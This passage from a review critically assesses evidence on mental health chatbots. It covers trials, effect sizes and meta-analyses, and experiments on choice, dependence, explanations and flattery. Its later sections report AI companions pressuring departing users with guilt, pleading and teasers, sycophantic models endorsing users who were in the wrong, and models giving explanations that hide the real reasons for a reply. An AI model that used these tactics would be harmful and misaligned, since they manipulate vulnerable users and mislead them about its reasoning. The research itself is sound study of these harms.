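| Non-binary people | up 179% | down 5% |

The Mental Elf's *Are chatbots the answer to minimising inequalities in treatment access?*, an independent review, gives the underlying counts. Referrals to the services with the chatbot rose from 30,690 to 36,070, an increase of 17.5%. The reported 15% is the rise divided by the later total. If these services had grown only as fast as the matched ones, they would have received about 3,500 fewer referrals. The figure for non-binary people is less stable. It was 235% in the 2023 version, and its confidence interval implies only about 100 referrals of non-binary people before the launch.

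The services chose whether to adopt the chatbot, so those that did may also have been keener to attract patients in other ways. Habicht and colleagues reply that none of the services adopted it as part of a wider digital programme, and that referrals rose when it launched. The chatbot therefore probably helped, but its AI may not have been the reason. It popped up on the screen, while patients had to look for the web form. A plain form that popped up might have brought in many of the same people. In a separate randomised experiment, people preferred Limbic's chatbot to a web form and to a chatbot without AI, but they were only imagining that they needed a referral. Most of the 2023 paper's authors are employees and shareholders of Limbic.

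Patients' comments may help explain why referrals from minorities rose most. Software sorted 42,332 comments by theme, with only moderate accuracy. People from gender minorities mentioned the absence of a human more often than other patients, while Asian and Black patients more often said the process had made them realise they needed help. However, Sin (2024) points out in *An AI chatbot for talking therapy referrals* that the web form involved no human either. All the comments also came from people who had finished the referral.

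Self-referral itself may account for part of the effect. *Improving access to psychological therapy* evaluated an early version of the English programme in Newham, east London, where Black patients made up 22.2% of self-referrals and 15.9% of doctors' referrals. In interviews for *LGBTQ+ experiences of accessing NHS adult mental health services during COVID-19*, bisexual and gender-minority participants also preferred to refer themselves, because it let them stay anonymous and avoid judgment. A service without the money for a chatbot could therefore start by making its ordinary self-referral form easier to find.

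Sin adds that online referral still misses people who lack the skills or means to use the internet, and those too ill to try, who may need help most. The increase in referrals did not significantly lengthen waits or reduce the share of patients clinicians assessed. But the study counted people who asked for therapy and did not establish whether the additional patients completed treatment or felt better afterwards.

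## Trials that measure well-being

To learn whether a chatbot makes people feel better, researchers have to compare its users with similar people who didn't use it. In Spring Health's pilot, Graupensperger and colleagues recorded small to moderate decreases in depression and anxiety over two weeks, but had no comparison group. People often join such a study when they feel worse than usual, and many feel better two weeks later whatever they do.

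A randomised trial assigns people by chance to a chatbot group or a comparison group. If the trial is large enough, the groups start out alike in severity, age, hopefulness and all other traits, including those nobody measured. Both groups then recover naturally at about the same rate, so a later difference between them is probably due to the chatbot. Natural recovery can be considerable. In one trial described below, people on a waiting list improved by 2.6 points on a depression scale in four weeks and by 4.2 points in eight.

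### Comparison groups

The same chatbot can look impressive or useless depending on what the other group receives.

| Comparison group | What it means if the chatbot group does better |
|---|---|
| Waiting list | Having the chatbot now is better than waiting for it |
| Assessment only | Having the chatbot is better than just filling in questionnaires |
| Workbook or e-book with the same exercises | Conversation adds something to the exercises |
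| Another chatbot | This chatbot's design adds something to what any chatbot provides |
| Human care | The chatbot helps more than the people it might replace |

A waiting list is the easiest comparison for a chatbot to beat. People on the list know they have missed out, and some may put off looking for other help because they expect to get the chatbot soon. Those given the chatbot know they have it, and may report feeling better partly because they expect to. The comparison is still useful to a health service whose patients would otherwise wait for months, but it can't show which part of a product helped.

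### Scales and effect sizes

Nearly all the results in these trials come from short questionnaires that participants fill in themselves.

| Scale | What it covers | Range |
|---|---|---|
| PHQ-9 | Nine symptoms of depression over the past two weeks | 0 to 27, higher is worse |
| GAD-7 | Seven symptoms of anxiety over the past two weeks | 0 to 21, higher is worse |
| WSAS | How far symptoms interfere with work, home, social life and close relationships | 0 to 40, higher is worse |
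| WHO-5 | Five signs of positive well-being over the past two weeks | 0 to 25, higher is better |

A difference can be statistically significant and still too small for anyone to notice. *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot* (Kuta, Novak and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research that puts the smallest change that matters to a patient at about 3.3 points on the PHQ-9 and 3.7 on the GAD-7. Other researchers set the PHQ-9 threshold at five points.

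To compare results from different scales, researchers convert them into an effect size, usually Cohen's *d*:

*d* = (average change with the chatbot − average change in the comparison group) / standard deviation.

The standard deviation measures how widely people's scores vary. In Kuta and colleagues' trial, a therapy chatbot lowered PHQ-9 scores by 2.67 points more than assessment alone did. The standard deviation at the start was about 5.7, so *d* was −2.67 / 5.7, or about −0.47. The minus sign means fewer symptoms, although some papers leave it out. By a common rule of thumb, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. If scores follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.47 means a randomly chosen chatbot user has about a 63% chance of doing better than a randomly chosen person from the comparison group, compared with 50% if there were no effect.

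### Chatbots compared with waiting

Therabot is a therapy chatbot that runs on a language model trained further on mental health dialogues selected by experts. According to Dartmouth's *Nicholas Jacobson Recognized for Foundational Therabot Trial* (2026), Jacobson's lab has been developing it since 2019. His team also ran the Therabot trial that Heinz and colleagues published in March 2025. They enrolled 210 American adults who had clinically significant depression or anxiety or were at high risk of an eating disorder. They randomly assigned 106 to Therabot for four weeks and 104 to a waiting list. Only seven people dropped out over eight weeks.

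*GenAI chatbots can treat clinical level mental health symptoms*, an independent review by the National Elf Service, reports that PHQ-9 scores fell by 6.1 points with Therabot and 2.6 on the waiting list. The gap was about the same four weeks later. The effects were large for anxiety (0.84) and worries about weight (0.82). The review also notes that participants knew which group they were in and that about 27% were receiving other treatment.

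Staff read all of Therabot's replies after it sent them. They contacted participants 15 times over safety concerns and 13 times to correct something inappropriate that Therabot had written. At the same rate, a service with 100,000 users would need about 26,000 such contacts. The trial tested a chatbot with close human supervision, so a company that left out the supervision would be offering a different treatment.

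Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) reports that participants could trust and communicate with Therabot about as well as with a mental health professional. Their ratings show that they felt a bond with Therabot, and the symptom scores show that using it was better than waiting. But the trial had no group that saw a therapist, so neither result shows that Therabot works as well as therapy.

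Flourish, an app for university students, aims to prevent problems instead of treating them. Its chatbot, Sunnie, asks how users feel and suggests activities such as writing in a journal or complimenting a friend. Cachia, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AI for Proactive Mental Health*, randomly assigned 486 undergraduates at three American institutions to the app or a waiting list for six weeks. They asked students with the app to use it at least twice a week, and the students used it on 3.5 days on average.

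Students with the app reported more positive feelings by the end (*d* = 0.33), and their loneliness fell slightly faster than that of students on the waiting list. Their resilience and sense of belonging rose. Mindfulness and flourishing held steady in the app group but declined in the waiting-list group. Depression, anxiety and stress did not change significantly.

The benefits were small, and none of the changes over time would have been statistically significant if Cachia and colleagues had applied a strict correction for testing ten outcomes, which requires a *p*-value below 0.005 for each. The reported statistics also suggest that only about 350 of the 486 students contributed to the final comparison of positive feelings. Two of the researchers are employees and directors of the company that makes Flourish, and a third advises it and owns shares. The researchers who recruited students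 and collected the data had no such ties.

### Chatbots compared with other chatbots

Kuta and colleagues ran one of the few trials to compare a purpose-built system, ChatMind, with a general-purpose chatbot. ChatMind uses solution-focused therapy, in which the client describes a problem and looks for a small step that would improve things. The researchers randomised 185 English-speaking adults who were not in psychiatric treatment, and 147 eligible people completed the first questionnaire. For three weeks, 44 of them were to have three ChatMind sessions a week, 60 were to talk to ChatGPT equally often about whatever was bothering them, and 43 only filled in questionnaires.

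Compared with assessment alone, depression scores fell by 2.67 points more with ChatMind and 2.47 points more with ChatGPT. Both differences were significant but smaller than the 3.3 points that patients are likely to notice. Anxiety and WHO-5 well-being did not improve significantly with either chatbot. ChatMind did not do significantly better than ChatGPT on any measure, and the difference in depression was close to zero (*d* = −0.03).

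The 95% confidence interval for the difference between ChatMind and ChatGPT runs from −0.46 to 0.39, so ChatMind could be moderately better or moderately worse. The researchers had planned the trial to detect only very large effects. Only 60 to 65% of each group completed the final questionnaire, which adds to the uncertainty. Those who stayed tended to be younger and more positive about AI, so the results may not apply to sceptics.

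People assigned to ChatGPT were also more likely to complete all their sessions (38 of 60) than those assigned to ChatMind (17 of 44), which was harder to set up and more rigid. The researchers reported no adverse events. They had recruited partly through another app owned by ChatMind's parent company, so some participants already used wellness apps.

After this trial, companies that claim a therapeutic design makes their product more effective have the burden of proving it. Such a design may still improve safety or privacy, which a trial of symptoms doesn't measure.

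*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial in which a representative sample of 2,302 people in Britain talked to GPT-4o, a general-purpose model, for 20 minutes. Most discussed their health, career or relationships, while a comparison group chatted about hobbies. About 95% answered follow-up questions two to three weeks later.

By then, 75% of those who had discussed a personal problem said they had followed the advice, as did 62% of those with the most severe problems. Yet the people who had discussed a problem were no better off than those who had talked about hobbies. They had felt slightly worse immediately after the conversation, perhaps because they had spent 20 minutes thinking about a problem. Giving the model personal information made people somewhat more likely to follow its advice, and they reported higher well-being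 than people who received impersonal advice.

Everyone in the trial talked to a chatbot, so it can't show whether talking to one is better than not. It does show that whether people follow advice is a poor sign of whether they benefit. No participant reported distressing content, but a filter checked every reply and replaced any it classified as harmful. Without the filter, 22 people would have received at least one potentially harmful reply. Most of the team work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. Two list an affiliation with Limbic, although the trial didn't test a Limbic product.

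### Chatbots compared with human care

Comparisons with human care are rarer and harder to interpret. Stockholm University's *AI or human* (2026) describes a nine-week online course of cognitive behavioural therapy for 263 adults with social anxiety. In four of the six groups, participants received weekly written feedback on their homework from either an AI model or one of 13 therapists. The researchers told half of these participants the truth about who wrote the feedback and misled the rest, who had agreed beforehand that they might receive inaccurate information.

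About three-quarters of participants had expected a human to help them more than AI would, but average scores on a social anxiety scale fell from about 40 to 28 with AI feedback and to 26 with a therapist's. Symptoms and adverse effects did not differ measurably by who wrote the feedback or by who participants believed had written it. This design controls for expectations far better than a waiting list does. But a psychologist read every AI message before it was sent, and the feedback was a small part of a course that already works. The researchers say they have not shown that AI can replace psychologists, and they plan a larger trial to test whether the two kinds of feedback are equivalent.

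*Attachment, loneliness, and social support as moderators of conversational AI–based mental health* reports a trial with young adults in which an AI agent did better than group therapy on anxiety, well-being and life satisfaction. Among participants who began with clinical levels of anxiety, 56.5% no longer had them after using the AI agent, compared with 10.4% after group therapy. That 10.4% rate is low for therapy, so the group sessions may have suited these participants badly. Researchers need to compare a chatbot with effective human care to judge whether it can substitute for that care.

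### When use, satisfaction and symptoms come apart

A trial can only detect the kinds of well-being it measures. Flourish improved positive feelings without reducing depression, while ChatMind reduced depression without raising WHO-5 well-being scores. The participants may explain part of the difference, since students with few symptoms have little room to improve. But each team could report a success because it had chosen a measure on which its product did well, and would have reported a failure if it had measured only the other outcome.

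A trial of Limbic Care, an app from the company whose referral chatbot brought more patients into English services, shows this within a single product. *Increasing engagement with cognitive-behavioral therapy (CBT) using generative AI* (McFadyen, Habicht and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial, which recruited 540 American adults with symptoms of anxiety or depression who were not in therapy. The researchers randomly assigned 322 to the app and 218 to a digital workbook with the same course of exercises, and later excluded nine people in the workbook group who had seen both. They paid participants to answer weekly surveys but not to use either product. About 83% of each group answered the last survey, after six weeks.

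| Average over six weeks | App | Workbook |
|---|---|---|
| Times opened | 9.6 | 3.9 |
| Minutes of use | 60.7 | 15.9 |
| Fall in depression score (PHQ-9) | 2.67 | 2.68 |
| Fall in anxiety score (GAD-7) | 2.46 | 3.13 |

App users rated their product as easier to use and more personal, but not as significantly more satisfying or useful. The groups also improved equally in sleep and daily functioning. A further analysis found moderate evidence that symptoms fell equally in the groups, which is a stronger result than failing to find a difference.

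People spent almost four times as long on the app as on the workbook, which would make the app a great success if judged by use. (The true gap may be somewhat smaller, because about a tenth of the workbook group printed it.) But the two relieved symptoms about equally, so someone judging by symptom relief might prefer the workbook, which took less time and needs no language model. App users also came to trust AI well-being apps more, although the app had relieved their symptoms no more than a static document would have.

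McFadyen and colleagues offer two reasons to think the app may still have an advantage. People who used either product for longer improved faster. App users who chose its guided sessions, in which the chatbot explores a problem and then suggests an exercise, also improved more in daily functioning than people who actively used the workbook. Both findings are weak evidence because participants decided how much to use the products and which features to try, and people who are already recovering may have more energy for exercises.

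The trial had no untreated group, so it isn't certain that either product helped. McFadyen and colleagues argue that a fall of about 2.7 points is more than people on waiting lists typically achieve, but people on the waiting list in the Therabot trial improved by almost exactly as much in four weeks. Although they had more severe symptoms, and so more room to improve, their results show that a fall of this size is weak evidence by itself that a product works.

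The paper lists Limbic among its authors' affiliations. The team also changed one of its main outcomes from completing therapy to time spent, because it couldn't track which workbook pages people had read. This is a reasonable explanation, but time spent was also the outcome on which a chatbot was most likely to do better than a workbook.

A company can avoid this ambiguity by choosing its main measure before it builds the product and explaining why that measure matters to users. Ruth started using her app to sleep better, so its developers should first measure her sleep, and then whether she copes better at work and sees her friends. They should count extra hours of use as a drawback unless they bring extra benefit.

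### How the trials fit together

The results of single trials vary by chance, so researchers combine them in meta-analyses, which average the effects and give more weight to more precise estimates. *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots for anxiety and depression* (Yuan, Dong and colleagues, November 2026) combined ten trials with 1,301 participants. On average, the chatbots reduced depression (*d* = −0.40). Their effect on anxiety, which eight of the trials measured, was not significant (*d* = −0.03).

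None of the trials described so far is among the ten. Eight of the ten tested chatbots that select replies from a prepared set, so the average mainly reflects this older kind of system. In one of the ten, the first randomised trial of any mental health chatbot, students used Woebot for two weeks. Its results fit the average well, with an effect of about 0.44 on depression and no significant difference in anxiety, according to *Clinical Efficacy, Therapeutic Mechanisms, and Implementation Features of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Based Chatbots*.

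The newer trials give similar results for depression only when the comparison group received little or nothing.

| Chatbot | Comparison | Difference in depression |
|---|---|---|
| Therabot | Waiting list | 3.5 points on the PHQ-9 |
| ChatMind | Assessment only | 2.7 points |
| ChatGPT | Assessment only | 2.5 points |
| Flourish | Waiting list | Not significant |
| ChatMind | ChatGPT | Not significant |
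| Limbic Care | Workbook | Not significant |

An effect of −0.40 is about 2.3 points on the PHQ-9 if the standard deviation is the same as in Kuta and colleagues' trial. That is close to the results for ChatMind and ChatGPT but smaller than Therabot's. Therabot's larger effect may be partly due to its trial's more severely ill participants and attentive staff. *Efficacy of artificial intelligence-driven conversational agents (chatbots) for mental health promotion*, a review of trials with university students, found the same pattern. Chatbots reduced depression by 0.41 compared with little or no treatment, but had no reliable advantage over another conversational program.

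Yuan and colleagues' own breakdown seems to contradict this. Chatbots did better against books (−0.53) than against waiting lists (−0.19), although a book should be harder to beat. This is most likely because the trials differed in other ways. The five comparisons with books had only 312 people in total, and most involved students or other young adults. The waiting-list trials had 814 people, more than half of them in a single trial in Malawi that found almost no effect. A trial that randomly assigned people to a chatbot, a book or a waiting list would give a much better answer.

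The average of −0.40 may also overstate the benefit. Yuan and colleagues report effects of −0.25 for chatbots that select replies and −0.27 for those that generate them, and no weighted average of these can equal −0.40. They probably gave large trials more weight in the breakdown than in the overall figure, which would mean that effects were smaller in the larger trials. This pattern often appears when small trials with disappointing results go unpublished, and one of their tests showed signs of this bias. They rate the certainty of the evidence as low and estimate that the true effect in a new trial could lie between −1.09 and 0.30, so some chatbots may not help at all.

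Generative chatbots may do no better. *Generative AI Fails to Prove Standalone Therapy Value* (Yesil, 2026) summarises a meta-analysis of 20 trials of generative AI, which found an effect of −0.21 on depression and no significant effect on anxiety. With a stricter statistical method, the effect on depression was no longer significant either. Fourteen of the 20 trials had a high risk of bias.

Therabot's large effect on anxiety is hard to reconcile with these averages. One possible reason for the difference is that its participants included people with clinically significant anxiety, whereas many trials enrol people with milder symptoms. Yuan and colleagues suggest that the average may also be poor because only one of their ten trials used exposure therapy, an effective treatment for several kinds of anxiety in which people gradually face what they fear. During exposure, a therapist watches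 how frightened the client is and adjusts the pace, which is difficult for a chatbot that has only the client's words.

### What short trials cannot show

Most of these trials lasted between three and eight weeks, but people may use a chatbot for years. An early benefit could fade, and habits such as turning to the chatbot before friends could take months to form. One of the few longer trials gave new and expectant mothers a generative chatbot for a year. Yesil reports in *AI Chatbots Fail to Lower Maternal Mental Distress* (2026) that the chatbot did not reduce their anxiety or depression.

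Trials also tend to leave out the people most likely to come to harm. McFadyen and colleagues excluded anyone who reported being at risk of self-harm, and Kuta and colleagues excluded people in psychiatric treatment. These precautions are sensible, but they mean that a finding of no harm applies to people in less danger than many who use chatbots at home.

The way researchers ask about harm also affects which harms they can detect. McFadyen and colleagues asked every week about any new physical or mental health problem, whatever its cause. About 37% of app users and 38% of workbook users reported one, and none was serious. These similar rates are reassuring about common harms, but a rare harm would barely change them, because a few people who became delusional or suicidal would be counted with hundreds of colds, injuries and bad weeks at work. An average symptom score can also miss rare harms,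 since it can improve while a few people get much worse.

By the same arithmetic as for the simulated conversations, if none of 322 app users suffers a serious harm, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.9%, or 9,000 people in every million. Comparing two groups takes far more participants. Suppose that one person in 1,000 would have a serious crisis during the trial without the chatbot, and that the chatbot doubles the risk. To have an 80% chance of detecting the increase, researchers would need about 23,500 people in each group, or 47,000 total. Luettgau and colleagues' trial, the largest described here, had 2,302 participants.

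## Experiments on choice, dependence and understanding

A symptom score can't show whether people still make their own decisions or understand the system they use. After three weeks with her app, Ruth might sleep better but have stopped calling her friends without deciding to. To detect such changes, researchers vary one feature of a conversation at random and record what people choose, do or believe.

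### Choosing between a person and AI

In many earlier studies, people rated supportive messages from AI above those from humans, but most didn't know who had written the messages and couldn't choose the source. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) studied people who knew the source and had a preference.

Participants in two American experiments recalled an emotional experience from the past month and said whether they would rather discuss it with an AI chatbot or another participant. The researchers then assigned each person a partner largely by chance, regardless of their choice, and told them whether it was the chatbot or a person. Each pair exchanged text messages for five minutes. The chatbot ran on GPT-4o in the first experiment and Claude Opus 4.6 in the second, and the human listeners received the same instructions as the chatbot to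 be supportive. The analysis covers 944 people, about two-thirds of whom had chosen AI. Participants generally expected a human to be more supportive but more judgmental.

People who chose AI and got it were the most satisfied, scoring over a point higher on a seven-point scale than any group that talked to a human. People who wanted a human but got AI were about half a point more satisfied than those who talked to a human, but did not rate the AI as more empathetic. A model judge rated the AI's replies as equally empathetic whether or not people had chosen it, so the difference probably came from how people received the replies.

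The researchers randomised participants' partners but not their preferences, so the people who chose AI may simply have been people who like AI, and having the choice may have added nothing. A group who were not asked for a preference would help to separate the effect of choosing from the effect of liking AI. The human listeners were also untrained strangers, so the result offers little evidence about friends or therapists. It should still concern any health service that plans to move patients to a chatbot without asking them, because those patients may not value it as much as volunteers do.

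After the conversation, participants said whom they would choose next time. The last column below shows their answers, as reported by Shi and colleagues. The middle column is calculated from the paper's counts of participants' initial choices.

| Assigned partner | Chose AI beforehand | Would choose AI next time |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 67.7% | 70.1% |
| Human | 62.2% | 45.5% |

Shi and colleagues conclude that talking to AI makes people more likely to choose it again. This is true relative to talking to a human, but most of the difference arose because people who talked to a stranger became more willing to talk to one again. They had found the stranger much less judgmental than they expected. The earlier and later questions were worded slightly differently, so the comparison over time is approximate.

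In a longer study run with OpenAI, researchers asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned participants to discuss personal topics, non-personal topics or whatever they liked. Before and after the study, participants marked whom they would choose to talk to about personal issues, and could mark both AI and humans.

| Topics | Would choose AI | Would choose a human |
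|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% before, 43.2% after | 82.6% before, 72.3% after |
| Open-ended | 24.9% before, 34.4% after | 80.5% before, 75.1% after |
| Non-personal | 20.2% before, 19.0% after | 83.1% before, 81.6% after |

Because participants were randomly assigned topics, the difference between the groups is good evidence that personal conversations moved preferences towards AI. Familiarity from a month of using ChatGPT would have affected the non-personal group too. Preferences for AI also grew in the open-ended group, where only about a tenth of conversations concerned emotional support, so a general-purpose chatbot might change where people look for support even if they mostly use it for other things. However, only the personal-topic group showed a significantly larger fall in choosing humans than the non-personal group.

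The sample leaves out many people who might have disliked the routine. Of the 2,539 people who enrolled, the analysis excluded most of those who missed daily tasks or surveys. The researchers also recorded what people said they would do, and didn't check whether anyone confided less in friends.

### Ordinary learning or a loss of autonomy

In the short experiments, participants who had wanted a human but got AI raised their estimate of its emotional support to about the level that people who chose AI had started with. They had reason to change their minds, because the experience was better than they had expected. Like someone who tries swimming, enjoys it and gives up running, they learned something about what they like. The people who warmed to strangers learned in the same way, and nobody would say that the strangers took away their autonomy.

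But from five minutes of support, people learn how the conversation feels and very little about how a year of such conversations would affect their friendships. A person can make a sensible choice each evening and still end up more isolated than they would have chosen to be. Friends who never get a call may also stop calling, which leaves fewer people to choose from later. On the relational view of autonomy, this narrowing of options is a loss even if each choice was reasonable.

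In the 28-day study, people whose chatbot validated their feelings more often were more likely to prefer AI afterwards. The odds roughly doubled for each standard deviation of extra validation. This correlation may not be causal, since people who already lean towards AI may write in ways that invite validation. But if a company trains its model to validate people whatever they say, users are judging AI on evidence that the company has biased in its own favour.

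The results so far fit ordinary learning better than lost autonomy, because the change followed from experience and nearly three-quarters of the personal group would still choose a human. Researchers could test this directly with Marilyn Friedman's standard, which is whether people accept a preference on reflection. They could show participants how their answers had changed, tell them what is known about long-term use, and let them choose again. If people then returned to their earlier answers, they had probably acquired the new preference without meaning to.

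### Flattering advice

People can learn the wrong lesson from a conversation they enjoyed. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 language models on 2,000 Reddit posts whose writers the community had judged to be in the wrong. On average, the models sided with the writer 51% of the time.

The researchers then had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their own lives with one of two versions of a chatbot. The flattering version endorsed users' actions about as often as leading commercial models do, and the other was much less inclined to. After eight turns, people who had talked to the flattering version rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale. They were about half a point less willing to apologise, improve the situation or change their own behaviour. They also trusted the chatbot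 more and were keener to use it again. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the paper, reports that people rated the flattering replies 9% higher in quality. Those replies also mentioned the other person in the conflict less often, which may be how they narrowed people's view of it.

The experiment compared two kinds of advice and had no group without advice, so the less flattering chatbot may have caused part of the gap by making people doubt themselves. Either way, a chatbot setting that users can't see could change how they view a quarrel with a sister. The changed view may not always be worse. The experiment deliberately used minor conflicts, and a depressed person who blames herself for everything, or one whose partner mistreats her, may do well to apologise less.

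The finding also rules out trust, perceived quality and willingness to return as easy measures of autonomy. All three rose with the chatbot's influence, so a developer who used them to check for manipulation would see stronger influence as a sign of less manipulation.

### Trying to leave

The clearest evidence of influence against a person's own wishes comes from how AI companion apps reply when users say goodbye. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examined 200 of these replies from each of six apps. In each conversation, GPT-4o wrote the user's messages for four exchanges, followed by a preset goodbye. Two people then checked whether the app's reply put emotional pressure on the user to stay.

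The chatbots' replies pressured the user in 59% of cases on PolyBuzz, 57% on Talkie, 31% on Replika, 26.5% on Character.ai and 13.5% on Chai. Flourish, the well-being app for students, did so in none of its 200 replies, so its true rate is probably below 1.5%. The pressure didn't depend on a long relationship with the user, because it appeared after only four exchanges.

To test whether such replies work, the researchers had 1,161 American adults chat with an AI companion for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. The companion answered with an ordinary farewell or one of five tactics, and participants could leave at once or stay for up to ten minutes.

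| Reply to the goodbye | Average time stayed | Average messages sent |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary farewell | 16 seconds | 0.2 |
| Pleading that it needs the user | 42 seconds | 0.9 |
| Complaining that the user is leaving too soon | 43 seconds | 1.0 |
| Demanding an answer | 55 seconds | 1.5 |
| Pretending to hold the user back | 63 seconds | 1.6 |
| Hinting that it has one more thing to say | 98 seconds | 3.6 |

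Curiosity explained why people stayed when the companion hinted at something more, and anger led people to write more in reply to all five tactics. Enjoyment did not explain why they stayed. The researchers also read 250 conversations in which people kept writing. In about three-quarters, the person repeated that they wanted to go. Many were being polite, and one reassured the companion, "You have been more than enough."

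An extra minute is a small harm, and people in a paid study may have felt they ought to answer, but the result matters more for an app that does this every night. A company also can't rely on complaints to reveal the problem. The hint kept people longest, yet only about 4% of those who stayed after it reacted negatively, compared with a third after the pretended restraint. In a further experiment, needy and coercive replies made people think worst of the app, so a company has more commercial reason to avoid those replies than to avoid the hint.

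A rule about goodbyes, such as the first requirement suggested for Ruth's sleep app, would also not cover most conversations. De Freitas and colleagues found a goodbye in 11.5% of 20,810 real conversations on Flourish. Goodbyes were much more common in long conversations, where pressure to stay would matter most, but a company also has to check what its app does when people stop writing without saying goodbye.

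### Dependence over days and weeks

*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, found little sign that people become more attached to chatbots that remember what users told them, as many now do. For five days, 992 people spent 15 to 20 minutes a day getting relationship advice from a chatbot. One version had no memory, another received summaries of earlier conversations, and a third received a profile based on a questionnaire.

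In all three groups, people felt closer to the chatbot each day, at about the same rate. In a final task, they looked for new uses for a household object while the AI suggested some that were impossible. People with a personalised chatbot accepted no more of the impossible ideas than the others did. The growing closeness most likely came from repeated use, although five days is too short to show the effect of a chatbot remembering what people confide in it over months.

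Less reassuringly, people who used either the version without memory or the one that remembered conversations became less comfortable asking other people for advice, while those whose chatbot had a questionnaire profile did not. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that a chatbot quoting survey answers seems more like a machine, and so less like a replacement for a friend, but they didn't test this explanation. They also had no group without a chatbot, so five days of thinking about difficult relationships, rather than the chatbot, might have put people off asking for advice.

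In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) randomly assigned 183 people to chat with Replika or, as a control, to play word games such as Wordle for at least ten minutes a day. After 21 days, the 155 who finished showed no significant difference between the two groups in loneliness, social health or effects on their relationships. But with fewer than 80 people in each group, the trial could reliably detect only effects of about 0.45 standard deviations or more. If one user in 50 became dependent, the Replika group would have included only one or two dependent users.

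In a follow-up survey four weeks later, 22% of respondents had kept using Replika after the study, compared with 62% for the word games. Continued use is engagement, and it becomes dependence only if people find it hard to cut down and other parts of their lives suffer, so the figures don't show that word games cause more dependence. The participants also hadn't gone looking for a companion, unlike people who download Replika because they are lonely.

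People who had a stronger desire for company at the start saw Replika as more humanlike, and those who saw it as more humanlike reported larger effects on their relationships, mostly good ones. These are correlations between people's own answers. Seeing Replika as humanlike made no measurable difference on the separate scale of social health.

Guingrich and Graziano also summarise another analysis of the 981 people who used ChatGPT for 28 days. Those who talked to it for longer tended to be lonelier, more dependent and less sociable, but the associations were very small. Loneliness could also be a cause of longer use rather than a result, since lonely people have more reason to keep talking. To measure dependence better, researchers could ask volunteers to stop using the chatbot for a week and record how many manage it and what they do instead.

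### Telling people that a reply comes from AI

Labelling flattering replies as AI-written may not protect people from their influence. Cheng and colleagues asked 801 people to imagine being in a conflict and read a reply about it. The researchers told half of them that a person had written the reply and the other half that an AI had, although AI had written every reply. Flattering replies made people feel more in the right and less willing to make amends, and the label made no significant difference to either effect.

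Shi and colleagues cite several studies in which people found the same kind of message less empathetic or satisfying when they believed it came from AI. An AI label could therefore make support less comforting without making bad advice less persuasive. Ruth still needs to know that she is writing to software, because this affects what she can expect from it and what she may want to tell it. But a company that tells her this has still done little to protect her from being misled.

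Reminders during a conversation also mostly repeat what users already know. The participants who chatted with Replika knew it was a chatbot, and some still attributed feelings or consciousness to it. In another experiment, Cheng and colleagues gave some replies a neutral, machine-like style and others a warm, human one. Flattery influenced people just as much in the neutral style, which should have kept them aware that the advice came from a machine. A reminder every few turns might work better, but neither result gives much reason to expect it.

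A warning is more likely to work if it tells people something new. A developer could randomly assign users to see nothing, a reminder that the chatbot is an AI, a warning that it tends to take their side, or a question about how the other person in a quarrel might describe it. The question may be the most promising, since flattering replies tended to leave the other person out. The developer should measure users' willingness to make amends and count how many leave when the message appears, because someone in distress may take it as a rejection. A similar trial could test Shi and colleagues' suggestion that chatbots could encourage users to contact people they know.

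### Whether people understand explanations

Experiments on explanations are scarce. In *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) searched a large database and found 18,254 papers on explainable AI. Only 253 had terms in their titles or abstracts that suggested an evaluation with people, such as "user feedback" or "human evaluation". The team read these and found that 128, or 0.7% of the total, had tested their methods on people.

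The true share is probably several times higher, because a paper that described its "participants" but used none of the search terms would have counted as untested. Suh and colleagues cite a review of 300 papers from leading conferences, one in five of which included an evaluation with users. Donoso-Guzmán, Sirka Kacafírková and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare*, found 82 suitable user studies in health care alone, which would be surprising if all fields together had produced only 128. Even so, researchers in explainable AI have seldom tested whether their work makes AI understandable to people.

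Many of the tests researchers do run are weak. Suh and colleagues describe papers that asked people a yes-or-no question about whether they thought something was explainable, or compared an explanation with one that contained obvious errors. Some relied on two or three experts, or on students standing in for doctors and pilots, and 13 didn't report how many people took part. Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues note that most evaluations measure understanding, trust and performance. A fluent explanation can raise trust without teaching people anything, so trust is a poor substitute for understanding or performance.

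In mental health, a good test would recruit people similar to the users and ask them to apply what they have read. Ruth's app might explain that "a safety team may review some conversations". Most people would say they understood this, but far fewer might correctly answer whether staff could read a message about suicide sent at two in the morning, and whether anyone would read it before the next day.

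### Whether the stated reasons are the real ones

Users can also fully understand a false explanation. When someone asks a chatbot why it gave an answer, the language model writes its explanation the same way it writes any other reply, and nothing requires that explanation to match the calculations behind the earlier answer. Researchers call an explanation faithful if it matches those calculations.

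A developer can test whether an explanation is faithful by changing a possible cause of the app's reply and seeing whether the reply changes. Suppose Ruth asks why the app was cautious about sleeping pills, and it gives only their general risks, without mentioning its stored note that she brought up suicidal thoughts a month ago. The developer sends her original question 20 times with the note and 20 times without it. If the app advises against the pills 18 times with the note and six times without it (invented figures), the note clearly affects its advice, and an explanation that omits it is incomplete in a way that matters to Ruth.

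Repeating this for many users and many possible causes shows which causes changed the reply. The share of those causes that the explanation mentioned is a rough score. It covers only causes the developer thought to vary, and it can miss causes that act together, because removing one may change nothing while the other remains.

Some models write out their reasoning before they answer. Because this reasoning can influence the answer, it is more informative than an explanation written afterwards, but it can still omit something that mattered. Pendse and colleagues worry that extra information makes replies look better founded. That worry is strongest here, because an unfaithful explanation would lend credibility to advice that was reached another way.

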